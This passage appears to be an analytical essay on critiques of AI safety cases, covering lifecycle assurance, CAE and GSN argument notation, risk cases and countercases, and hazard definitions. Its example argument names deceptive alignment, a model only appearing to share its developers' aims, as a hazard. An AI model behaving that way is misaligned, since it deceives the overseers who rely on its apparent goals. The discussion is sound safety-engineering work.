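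Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing only a finished model for dangerous behaviour is like relying on a test flight alone. They want the case to begin with the choice of training data and continue until the model is retired. Otherwise, they warn, it could become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Leveson makes a similar complaint about after-the-fact assurance.

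The criticism applies more to some developers' work than to others'. Two of the four subclaims in Anthropic's argument about undetected misalignment concern training, so that argument covers part of development. But the models already existed when the company published it, and the claims don't show whether the argument changed how anyone trained the models.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a CAE diagram in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. The diagram's fault is that this step is invalid, since no set of tests can guarantee that there is no risk. The objection is weak as a complaint about notation, because CAE makes the argument element optional and GSN lets a solution support a goal directly.

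A third objection concerns "risk cases", arguments that a system is dangerous, which some researchers want regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't mean the two would work badly together. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar, the countercase, and giving a second team the job of finding dangers is one of the more obvious remedies for confirmation bias.

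Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about hazards. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer who uses that definition needs to decide how to treat a model that pursues the wrong goal but has so far caused only minor harm. Safety engineers would record the wrong goal as a hazard from the start, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be.

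To show what they want, the three researchers drew a GSN argument for the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events. In one, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, called deceptive alignment, the model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch has separate goals for development, deployment and the period after release. This is better than a single argument about release because it prompts developers to record what they did at each stage.

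The example is an illustration, and it would fail two of the tests if someone presented it as a finished case. Its two hazards can't support a claim about all catastrophic impact without a side claim that there are no other hazards. The solutions at the bottom cite published research on methods such as training models to reason about safety rules, not test results for a particular model. A developer would have to replace them with evidence about its own system, and a reviewer would have to check that it had.
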